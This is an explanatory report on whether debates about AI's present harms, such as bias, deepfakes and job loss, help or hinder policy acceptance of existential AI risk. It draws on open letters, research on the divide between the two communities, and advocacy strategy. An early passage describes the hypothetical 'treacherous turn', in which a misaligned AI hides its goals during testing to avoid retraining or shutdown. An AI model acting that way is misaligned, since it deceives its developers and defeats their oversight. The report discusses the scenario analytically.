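# Do Debates About AI's Present Harms Help or Hinder Policy Acceptance of Existential Risk from AI?

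## Two kinds of concern about AI, and what policy acceptance means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. When governments began to discuss it openly in 2023, they already faced demands to act on present harms, which are harms that AI is causing or is about to cause, such as bias, loss of privacy, deepfakes, job loss and harm to children. People who want governments to take existential risk seriously disagree about whether debates over present harms help or hinder their cause.

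Researchers and advocates in AI ethics work mainly on present harms, while those in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic and existential risk. Both communities want AI to benefit society, and Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, attributes the difference mostly to emphasis.

A typical concern of AI ethics comes from American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated widely used software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk, according to the New York Times (2016). The company kept its formula secret, so judges could do little to understand the scores.

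A typical concern in AI safety is that a system might deceive its developers. Suppose they train a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. While it has little power, revealing the difference would get it retrained or shut down, so it serves its goals better by behaving well and waiting. The developers see good behaviour in every test and give the system more power, until it no longer has a reason to hide its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this scenario the treacherous turn, and Häggström thinks it is becoming a serious obstacle to testing the most advanced models.

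### From a newspaper article to two open letters

The distraction argument holds that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in 2016 in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligent machines had attracted millions of dollars and were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She added that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an artificial "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat. A few months later, Crawford and Calo (2016) made a similar case to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between the two kinds of concern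 a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections.

Two open letters brought the dispute to a wider public in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, worried about propaganda and job losses as well as nonhuman minds and the loss of control of civilisation. They wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, and also to introduce watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. The letter is an example of linking, which means presenting existential risk and present harms together in one message, bill, summit or coalition.

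Linking the two concerns did not placate AI ethics researchers. Within days, four of them replied through the DAIR Institute (2023). They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models that the letter cites. They agreed with the proposal on watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They also complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the spread of synthetic media. The complaint about synthetic media is hard to reconcile with their agreement on watermarks, but they were right that the letter does not mention the workers who filter the output of these systems.

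The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, took the opposite approach in May. Its one-sentence statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and mentions no present harm. In a preamble, part of which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe AI risks amid so much talk of others. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, the organisers said it was crucial to address present harms too.

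On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They asked why anyone would trust our ability to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work on the AI we have. In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it and lets company executives dominate the conversation about regulation. The editorial also called for Britain's coming AI summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and communities at risk from them. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, greeted that request with a sigh. In July, Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things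 at once, and that Nature had been irresponsible to dismiss a risk it lacked the expertise to rule out.

*Nature*'s headline is close to what some in AI safety fear most, which this report calls derailment. Derailment means using present harms to move discussion or action away from existential risk, whether or not anyone intends it. A headline shows that somebody tried to change the subject, but it is much harder to establish whether any government changed course as a result.

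### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on both sides often call present harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these words run together four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future.
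- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether one looks at harms of every size or gives priority to the very large.

All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. The courtroom software is modest technology with well-documented faults, but the inequality it contributes to could last for generations. Lasting effects of present systems don't fit clearly into either the near-term or the long-term category, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected them for that reason.

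The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, since few experts expected it soon. But Bostrom, whom he was criticizing, had never claimed that it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

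Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have also moved closer since 2020, which is why Häggström wanted to drop "long-term" altogether. The most respected analysis of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many forecasters were talking about less than ten years. Several groups have shifted in the same direction, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, even though it had moved two years later over the previous twelve months. A 2023 survey of published AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the same survey had given in 2022.

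The most recent forecasts give even shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put the likely arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of a defence news site that superintelligence might come the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a much later median date of 2050, but its test was demanding, since it asked for the year in which more than half of the panel's own members would agree that AGI exists. Serious forecasters therefore place the danger anywhere between next year and mid-century, so "long-term" is not a useful description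 of it.

The labels "ethics" and "safety" also have faults, which *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists. Concern for future generations is an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it singles out. Still, the words remain in common use as names for the two communities.

### How separate the communities are

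In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used keyword lists, followed by a language model to remove false matches, to narrow these to 6,442 papers on ethics or safety. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, had keywords from both.

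They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one community. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of the pairs with one author in safety and one in ethics, compared with the 21.5 percent they would expect if they assigned the labels at random.

There is a gap, but some of the numbers look less dramatic next to their comparisons. Within ethics the five-step figure was only 15.0 percent, so ethics researchers were harder to connect to one another than to safety researchers. At seven steps the difference between the communities was no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact depends on a few brokers, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was 86.4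 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration would exist without any dispute between them. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The safety keywords also included jailbreaking and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), so a "safety" author in this study may have no interest in extinction.

Co-authorship cannot show what people believe. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control, a risk that AI safety researchers take seriously and AI ethics researchers mostly consider negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values, since safety researchers tend to consider everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Yet both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same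 rules.

### Four grades of policy acceptance

Policy acceptance means that a government officially treats a risk as real. It has four grades, and a government can reach the lower ones while giving up almost nothing.

The lowest level of policy acceptance is acknowledgement. Lazar and colleagues noted that by May 2023, 10 Downing Street had mentioned extinction risk from AI and the subject had come up in a White House strategy document. The next level is a place on the agenda, where officials set aside time to discuss what to do. The British government did this at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which had a session on losing control of advanced AI. The level above that is an institution or a budget. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same month, with public money and staff to test advanced models.

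The highest grade of acceptance is a binding rule. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Enacting it showed only partial acceptance of existential risk. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, so a legislator could vote for it without believing that AI might end humanity.

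### Policy windows, salience and the direction of influence

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point for explaining how a risk moves from one grade to the next. In it, the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to describe three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, a disaster or a worrying statistic turns a condition people had tolerated into a problem officials feel they must solve. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, and the feasible and acceptable ones survive. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections, lobbying and changes of government. When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, which is a limited period when action is possible.

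Kingdon's model offers some support to both sides of the dispute. He observed that success in one field often opens a window in a neighbouring one, because advocates can reuse the precedent and the winning coalition. In the United States, the 1966 traffic safety law preceded laws on coal mine safety in 1969 and general workplace safety in 1970. Similarly, a law against deepfakes might make a law on advanced AI easier to pass. But Kingdon also observed that windows close once policymakers feel they have dealt with the problem, and legislators who have just passed a deepfake law may feel they have dealt with AI.

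Political will depends partly on voters, and it is easy to mistake their concern about an issue for its salience, which is how high they rank it among all issues. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. That poll measured concern, because the pollster raised the subject and people reacted to it. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people, without prompting, to name the most important problem facing the country. Someone who thinks AI threatens humanity's future can still answer "prices". Politicians have more to fear from an issue that decides votes than from one that people merely find worrying when asked about it.

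This report asks how attention to AI's present harms affects concern about existential risk. Most published research has instead looked at how attention to existential risk affects concern about present harms, which is the subject of the distraction argument. Häggström offers a reason for this imbalance. In the literature he reviewed, calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

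Attention to AI's present harms could lower attention to existential risk (displacement) or raise it (spillover), and the same is true in reverse. According to Häggström, if total attention is fixed, any gain for one field is a loss for the other, but a gain may also increase the total. Knowing the effect in one direction does not settle the effect in the other. Someone who comes to fear extinction from AI may well start to distrust AI in general, including hiring software, but someone angry about biased hiring software need not draw any conclusion about superintelligence.

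There are three main positions on what to do. Some advocates of action on existential risk would keep it separate from present harms, because they expect that linking the two would make existential risk easier for critics to dismiss. Others, such as Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, think that work on present harms can help prevent the larger disaster, because it opens the policy window and because some measures have a co-benefit, meaning that they reduce both a present harm and a distant risk. Many in AI ethics, including the DAIR Institute, hold that policy should rest on present and demonstrated harms, regardless of how this affects the standing of existential risk.

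## The case for keeping existential risk separate from present harms

The people who most want to keep existential risk separate from present harms tend to expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within years, and expect it to be fatal. The most insistent are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. They object to campaigners who fear extinction but talk to politicians about something milder, though they don't deny that AI puts people out of work or helps fraudsters.

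Those campaigners were following the usual advice. In MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, its communications manager recalls that several people advised the institute to be more diplomatic, save up its credibility and stay inside the Overton window, the range of views that seem respectable at a given time. According to Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), policy experts told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction and that it should focus on "current issues". One of ControlAI's early campaigns was against deepfakes.

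### Four reasons not to lead with lesser issues

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think this advice is wrong. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. In an online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they give four reasons against leading with job loss, bioterrorism or data centres' water use.

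Their first reason is honesty. Someone who privately considers an issue secondary will argue for it badly, because whatever makes it secondary also makes the argument sound wrong. Listeners then decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and look for a better ally. In one small example, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and himself worries about extinction, called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone. But Habryka already knew what ControlAI cared about most, and without that knowledge a member of parliament might have noticed nothing odd.

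Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people worried about extinction don't need to present their worry as concern about lesser dangers. Soares describes a dinner where guests who worried about AI tried to persuade an elected official by bringing up terrorists using it. The official replied that his own fears were much worse: AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. But the story concerns one unnamed official, and Soares mentions that people have suggested to him that such officials just say what their supporters want to hear.

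Rules that would deal with deepfakes, or even AI-assisted bioterrorism, would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have watched friends in policy work draw attention to the bioterrorism problem for years, and as far as they can tell, those efforts have produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence.

Finally, there may not be enough time for a campaign that starts with familiar problems and works up to superintelligence, which would take years. Soares and Yudkowsky cite the heads of AI companies, who talked about AI that would outperform human researchers within one to four years. This argument depends on the forecast, since someone who expects such systems in 2050 has plenty of time for a gradual approach.

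### Speaking plainly, and the fear of backlash

Soares made a more personal version of the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a few months before the book came out. He says that listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a claim, so they will treat the danger as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

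Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what people say, not their tone. A person can be polite, invite disagreement and still be courageous, so long as they name what they think is the main problem. His example of cowardice is someone who fears superintelligence but tells a politician that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. In the discussion below the essay, he listed the harms of this approach. It uses up a meeting that could have been about the larger danger, and it confuses people who are trying to understand the situation. It can also turn potential allies into opponents if they would agree about superintelligence but dislike regulation of ordinary technology.

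Soares's main evidence is how the book was received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. Soares had expected much less. But he reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Private praise does not count even as acknowledgement, the lowest grade of policy acceptance. More politicians did start talking about superintelligence in public that summer, which he and Yudkowsky took as a sign that their approach was working.

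It is hard to know how much plain speaking contributed to that. One critic in the discussion thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that he had been well received since the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had helped to move opinion. Both could be right. A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047, the failed California safety bill, said that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

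The usual objection to plain speaking is that it causes backlash, and Soares grants that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can provoke one. Another commenter warned him that many people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that arguing from a tiny chance does damage, but replied that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is tiny. When corrected, he accepted that some educated sceptics do. His advice therefore works best for people who think the danger is large, because an advocate who puts it at one in a hundred can't honestly tell listeners that AI is their most likely cause of death.

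A related worry is that talk of extinction doesn't move people to act. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From catastrophic to concrete*, campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur new to the field, makes a similar argument and cites a British trial in which extinction did less than other AI harms to make readers willing to act. But the entrepreneur also praises ControlAI for using the extinction message to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, so the message may persuade policymakers even if it doesn't mobilise the public. Neither source shows that it turns people against action, as a backlash would.

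Blunt warnings of extinction could have worse results than indifference. In 2026 an attack drew attention to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) raised the possibility that such violence was a foreseeable result of the way a technical community had sounded the alarm. The warnings could also lose credibility over time. If advanced AI takes decades, the politicians who spoke of extinction in 2023 may look foolish just as the danger becomes real, and their successors will be harder to convince. That has not happened so far. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a new wave of alarm, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described as reaching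 lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

### "Deal with present harms first"

A campaigner could follow all of Soares's advice and still be derailed, because other people bring up present harms too. Derailment might happen in five ways, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest way to use present harms against existential risk policy is to ask for delay. A critic allows that AI might become dangerous one day but asks officials to deal with present harms first. Since there will always be some present harm, officials never get to existential risk. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) is an example. It warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It recommends focusing on these instead, partly because doing so could also counter existential risks in the longer term. AlgorithmWatch,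 a European advocacy group, has a milder objection. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention.

These arguments concern how discussion of existential risk affects present harms, and they derail policy on existential risk only if officials act on them. The best evidence of derailment would be a government that cancelled a meeting or cut a budget devoted to existential risk and gave present harms as its reason. If governments kept working on existential risk after taking up present harms, that would count against the derailment claim.

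Even if discussing present harms weakens the case for existential risk, leaving them out offers campaigners little protection. The Center for AI Safety's statement didn't mention present harms and the Future of Life Institute's letter mentioned several, yet critics made much the same complaint about both, that present harms should come first. Critics can make that demand whatever a campaigner has said.

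### Attacking the weakest item

If a campaigner lists five dangers of AI, a critic can rebut whichever looks weakest and act as if the other four had been refuted too. An official who sees a poor argument about water use rebutted may then assume that the argument about superintelligence was no better.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 shows how this might work. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. In their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they promised a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", and the findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. But a writer for the magazine Asterisk pointed out that Sanders's public message led with electricity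 costs, the environment and jobs.

In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar criticized the bill for combining concerns about existential risk, household bills and jobs. She accused the sponsors of starting with the moratorium and then casting "a net of disparate fears" to win support for it. However, she thought the bill's reasoning about AI safety showed the problem most clearly, so her criticism was not limited to the concerns about household bills and jobs.

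To a critic who finds extinction far-fetched, existential risk is the weakest part of a bundled proposal, and including it weakens the case for addressing present harms. The DAIR Institute made a similar complaint about hype in the pause letter. Researchers could test which way the effect usually runs by collecting replies to bundled proposals and counting which concerns critics answer and which they ignore. If most critics ignore existential risk and attack something else, the case for separation gets stronger. The two replies considered here point the other way, but they are too few to settle the question.

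Even if a campaigner talks only about extinction, a critic can still attack the least plausible of the many stories about how AI might cause it.

### Counting AI as dealt with

Present harms could also crowd out existential risk without any involvement from critics, if Kingdon's policy window closes once legislators pass a law on deepfakes. Legislators have limited time for AI and want visible results, and such a law is easier to write and explain than a treaty on superintelligence.

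In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, says that his community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concerns look more legitimate by including problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but the term became too broad, so people popularised "AI existential safety" as a name for the community's original concern. When Krueger joined the British government's AI institute as a founding research director, his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher and not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

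Governments may have made a similar change. Policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit after two years in which safety had been prominent, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. But this doesn't prove that other subjects pushed existential risk out, since a government may lose interest in it for unrelated reasons and then fill the gap with something else. Stronger evidence would be legislators citing a law they had just passed on deepfakes or chatbots when they rejected a bill on advanced AI. If they passed that bill too, the earlier law would not have held back action on existential risk.

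### Taking on a party colour

Some present harms are already associated with one side of politics. A Republican who distrusts campaigns against racial bias may also distrust anything presented alongside them, including a warning about extinction. Krueger thinks this has happened. Early work to make language models safe focused heavily on racial and gender bias, and he says this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to associate "AI safety" with "wokeness" and dismiss all its concerns. Those concerns included unemployment, so at least one present harm was dismissed along with extinction. Krueger is unsure how well the tactic has worked.

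A post on the Sanders bill, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026), applies the same reasoning to the environment. It credits Sanders for raising existential risk but predicts that the public will see the bill as a complaint about water and electricity, which people already associate with data centres. Opponents could then present every later attempt to regulate AI as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. The post favours building a non-partisan coalition around the danger of superintelligence instead.

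Such a coalition has at least signed a joint statement. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. The statement addressed only superintelligence, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the left and right. This fits the idea that separation keeps existential risk out of party politics. However, signing a statement takes little commitment, and nobody tested whether conservatives would still have signed a version that also mentioned present harms.

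A fair test would show voters or legislators of both parties the same proposal on advanced AI, sometimes alone and sometimes next to a present harm, and measure whether mentioning the harm widens the gap in support between the parties. The result would probably depend on the harm. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have jointly proposed banning AI companions for children, so linking existential risk to child safety would not obviously make existential risk a left-wing cause.

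### Different remedies

The last mechanism is that campaigners might win everything they ask for on a present harm without reducing existential risk. For this reason, ControlAI's policy is not to support measures that fail to address extinction from superintelligence, such as data-centre moratoriums. It also opposes deregulation of AI.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour give reasons for keeping existential risk separate from present harms. They argue that if the United States banned new data centres, companies would invest in better algorithms and run them in existing data centres. GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Companies could also build data centres abroad, and the ban would not apply to Chinese companies.

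Leahy and Alfour also call such a ban "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence, which they think any country should ban on its own, from its precursors, such as computing power and today's AI systems. Armies, scientists and businesses use the precursors, so a country that gave them up while others kept them would be weaker. Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement that would prohibit superintelligence and monitor the precursors. Its rules would take effect only once enough countries had joined.

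That makes data centres a poor example of the general point. A rule on labelling deepfakes has almost nothing to do with superintelligence, but building superintelligence requires computing power, and Leahy and Alfour would themselves regulate computing power by treaty. They object to the moratorium mostly because one country would be acting alone. Even the critical post on the Sanders bill estimates that a year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by some months, which would matter to someone who thinks time is short.

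Local opposition, mostly over water, power bills and noise, blocked or delayed $130 billion of American data-centre construction in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The next few years may provide a rough test of this remedy. If the most capable models keep improving at the same rate, ControlAI will have been right about it. If they slow down, the local opponents will have helped to delay superintelligence, even though they never mentioned it.

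### Doubt as a political tool

These mechanisms can all operate without anyone acting in bad faith. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered what might happen if somebody did. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His model for the second kind was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled, so that governments would have no grounds to regulate. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming.

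Baum gave four reasons why the tactic could work even better for superintelligence:

- The experts whom the public would consult are often the people building the technology, or work for the companies that do.
- Many computer scientists were sceptical already, because earlier promises about AI had fallen flat and cost the field its funding. A company would not need to pay for sceptics.
- Nobody can settle the question by experiment, since a superintelligence that proved dangerous might leave no one to report the result.
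- Some of the companies run the search engines and social networks through which people learn about the subject.

In 2018 he found only hints of this, such as academics who played down superintelligence to protect the reputation of their field, and nothing on the scale of what the tobacco industry did. He also took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

Baum's paper is about doubt and does not describe the use of present harms to change the subject. A company could combine the two by saying that superintelligence is speculative and that officials should attend to real problems. But a company whose existing products cause present harms has reason not to draw attention to them. By contrast, Kayser-Bril argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that tobacco companies sowed doubt, whereas AI companies flood the debate with future risks.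 Baum also thought that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. If so, the industry would want to avoid discussion of present harms, and a campaigner who stayed silent about them would be helping it.

### Hiding a concern and linking it

People who defend separation often conflate the advice not to hide existential risk behind present harms with the advice not to mention the two together at all. Someone who tells a senator about job loss while secretly worrying about extinction goes against the first, but someone who says that AI is already taking people's jobs and may later kill everyone goes against only the second.

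Most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say supports only the first rule. A speaker who believes in two dangers can honestly mention both, and the official at Soares's dinner would presumably not have minded hearing about terrorists as well as superintelligence. Because the remedies differ, advocates have reason to ask for the right ones, but a coalition can do that while asking for other things. Short timelines count somewhat against linking the two issues, because discussing deepfakes leaves less of a meeting for existential risk, but they don't rule it out.

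Soares says his idea of courage allows for telling a senator who disagrees about extinction that they can still work together where their interests overlap. In the supplement to the book, he and Yudkowsky say pointing out how issues overlap could build support for action on superintelligence. But they don't expect the world to stumble on an adequate response without facing the main problem directly.

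The second rule has to rest on the harm a bundle might do if critics attack its weakest item, legislators run out of time, or one party claims the whole package. The evidence for these harms is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. ControlAI's refusal to support moratoriums isn't evidence for this rule either. Sanders named existential risk openly and ControlAI still rejected his remedy, so its objection was not that he had hidden anything or linked too many issues.

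PauseAI's British branch follows the first rule but not the second. It says openly that it wants a pause to avoid extinction, and in February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on existing harms. About 300 people came, with equal numbers from each group, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

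## The case that work on present harms prepares the way for existential risk

An alliance between people working on present harms and people working on existential risk makes more sense if progress on the first also helps with the second, and many who favour such alliances think it does. They expect this progress to get officials used to regulating AI, create laws and agencies that a later government can extend, win allies, and show on a small scale that developers can't fully control their systems. So far, these claims rest mostly on argument.

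### Baum's proposal for a truce

Before Seth Baum warned about politicised scepticism in 2018, he had spent several years looking for ways around the dispute. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) observed that philosophers often justify work against extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but that most people care little about those future lives. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25 percent a year and lives saved in 100 years at 8 percent. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years, or 2,200 people in a century.

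Baum therefore looked for reasons people already had. He took co-benefits from climate policy, where making a building more energy-efficient can save its owner money as well as cut emissions. He took "mainstreaming" from disaster planning, where it means building protection into something people already do, as when a town allows for storm surges in its ordinary planning. For AI, he suggested that worries about other technologies could lead to general technology regulation, which could then include rules on catastrophic AI.

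Baum thought that measures with ordinary benefits could remove a large part of all catastrophic risk, from pandemics to asteroids. But he made an exception for measures that require large sacrifices, such as giving up a dangerous technology altogether, which might be justifiable only by their benefits to the far future. ControlAI wants governments to give up superintelligence, so by Baum's reasoning governments might adopt audits and reporting rules for their ordinary benefits, but not a ban.

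Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, applied this approach to the dispute among AI experts. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different dividing line, which puts Kate Crawford and Nick Bostrom on the same side. "Societalists" want AI to be developed for its effects on society, while "intellectualists" want it developed for its own sake, as a scientific achievement.

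Baum suggested that societalists could work together to change the norms of the profession, so that AI researchers regard benefiting society as part of their job. The easiest place to start would be discrimination or the safety of self-driving cars. He expected the norm to last until advanced AI was near, and he thought some researchers who began to consider whom their work affects would come to care about future generations.

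They could also work on technical problems that today's systems share with future ones. In a popular version of the argument, Baum (2016) used unwanted side effects as an example. A drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade shares should not attack people. Third, they could work together on policy, because lawyers and officials learn how the technology works through rules for present AI, and those rules create government jobs for people who understand it.

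Baum advised that emphasising near-term AI would often be advantageous because researchers and officials care more about it, which is nearly the opposite of what Soares recommends. To show what his truce might sound like, Baum rewrote a passage of Crawford's New York Times article so that it attacked the intellectualists. The rewritten passage covers inequality, medical safety and military ethics before mentioning that there "may be some chance" of existential risk, so a reader could agree with all of it and still consider extinction the lowest priority.

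Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the two concerns should be bridged because each side could gain from the other's work. People who worry about the long term have reason to care about the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People who work on present harms could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. For example, someone drafting a rule on hiring software would want to know whether an AI agent will run the whole hiring process by the time the rule takes effect. This is a good reason for researchers to read each other's work, but it doesn't show that an official who works on AI bias becomes more likely to accept that AI poses a risk of extinction.

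### Getting AI onto the agenda

Governments usually start to regulate a technology after something has gone wrong. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms, and researchers and policymakers responded by drawing up ethical principles. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give examples of incidents changing policy, including the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions, a law on AI in video job interviews, and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves.

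Such scandals could help advocates concerned with existential risk, who would otherwise have to persuade legislators that AI needs regulation at all. After the first scandal, there are committees that have held hearings on AI, staff who know the subject and politicians who have said publicly that companies can't be left to themselves. An advocate who then raises loss of control only has to persuade officials to add one more danger to those they already accept.

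However, a hearing on AI also gives people a chance to say that existential risk doesn't belong there. At a series of AI events sponsored by the White House in 2016, many speakers stressed short-term concerns over long-term ones about artificial general intelligence, according to an account that Baum quotes. Derailment would look like this at an early stage, although nothing suggests that the government would otherwise have acted on existential risk in 2016.

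### Tools that a later law could extend

Suppose a government gives outside auditors the right to check hiring software for bias. Much of the difficulty is legal: how auditors get access to a company's model, what they must keep confidential, and what happens if the company refuses. Once legislators have settled these points for bias audits, they don't have to start again to add a test for whether a model deceives its evaluators.

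Liability could develop in a similar way. If courts make a company pay when its chatbot harms a child, they establish that developers are liable for harm their models cause, and the same principle would apply when an AI agent causes a much larger accident. Liability would do less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't reflect the full damage.

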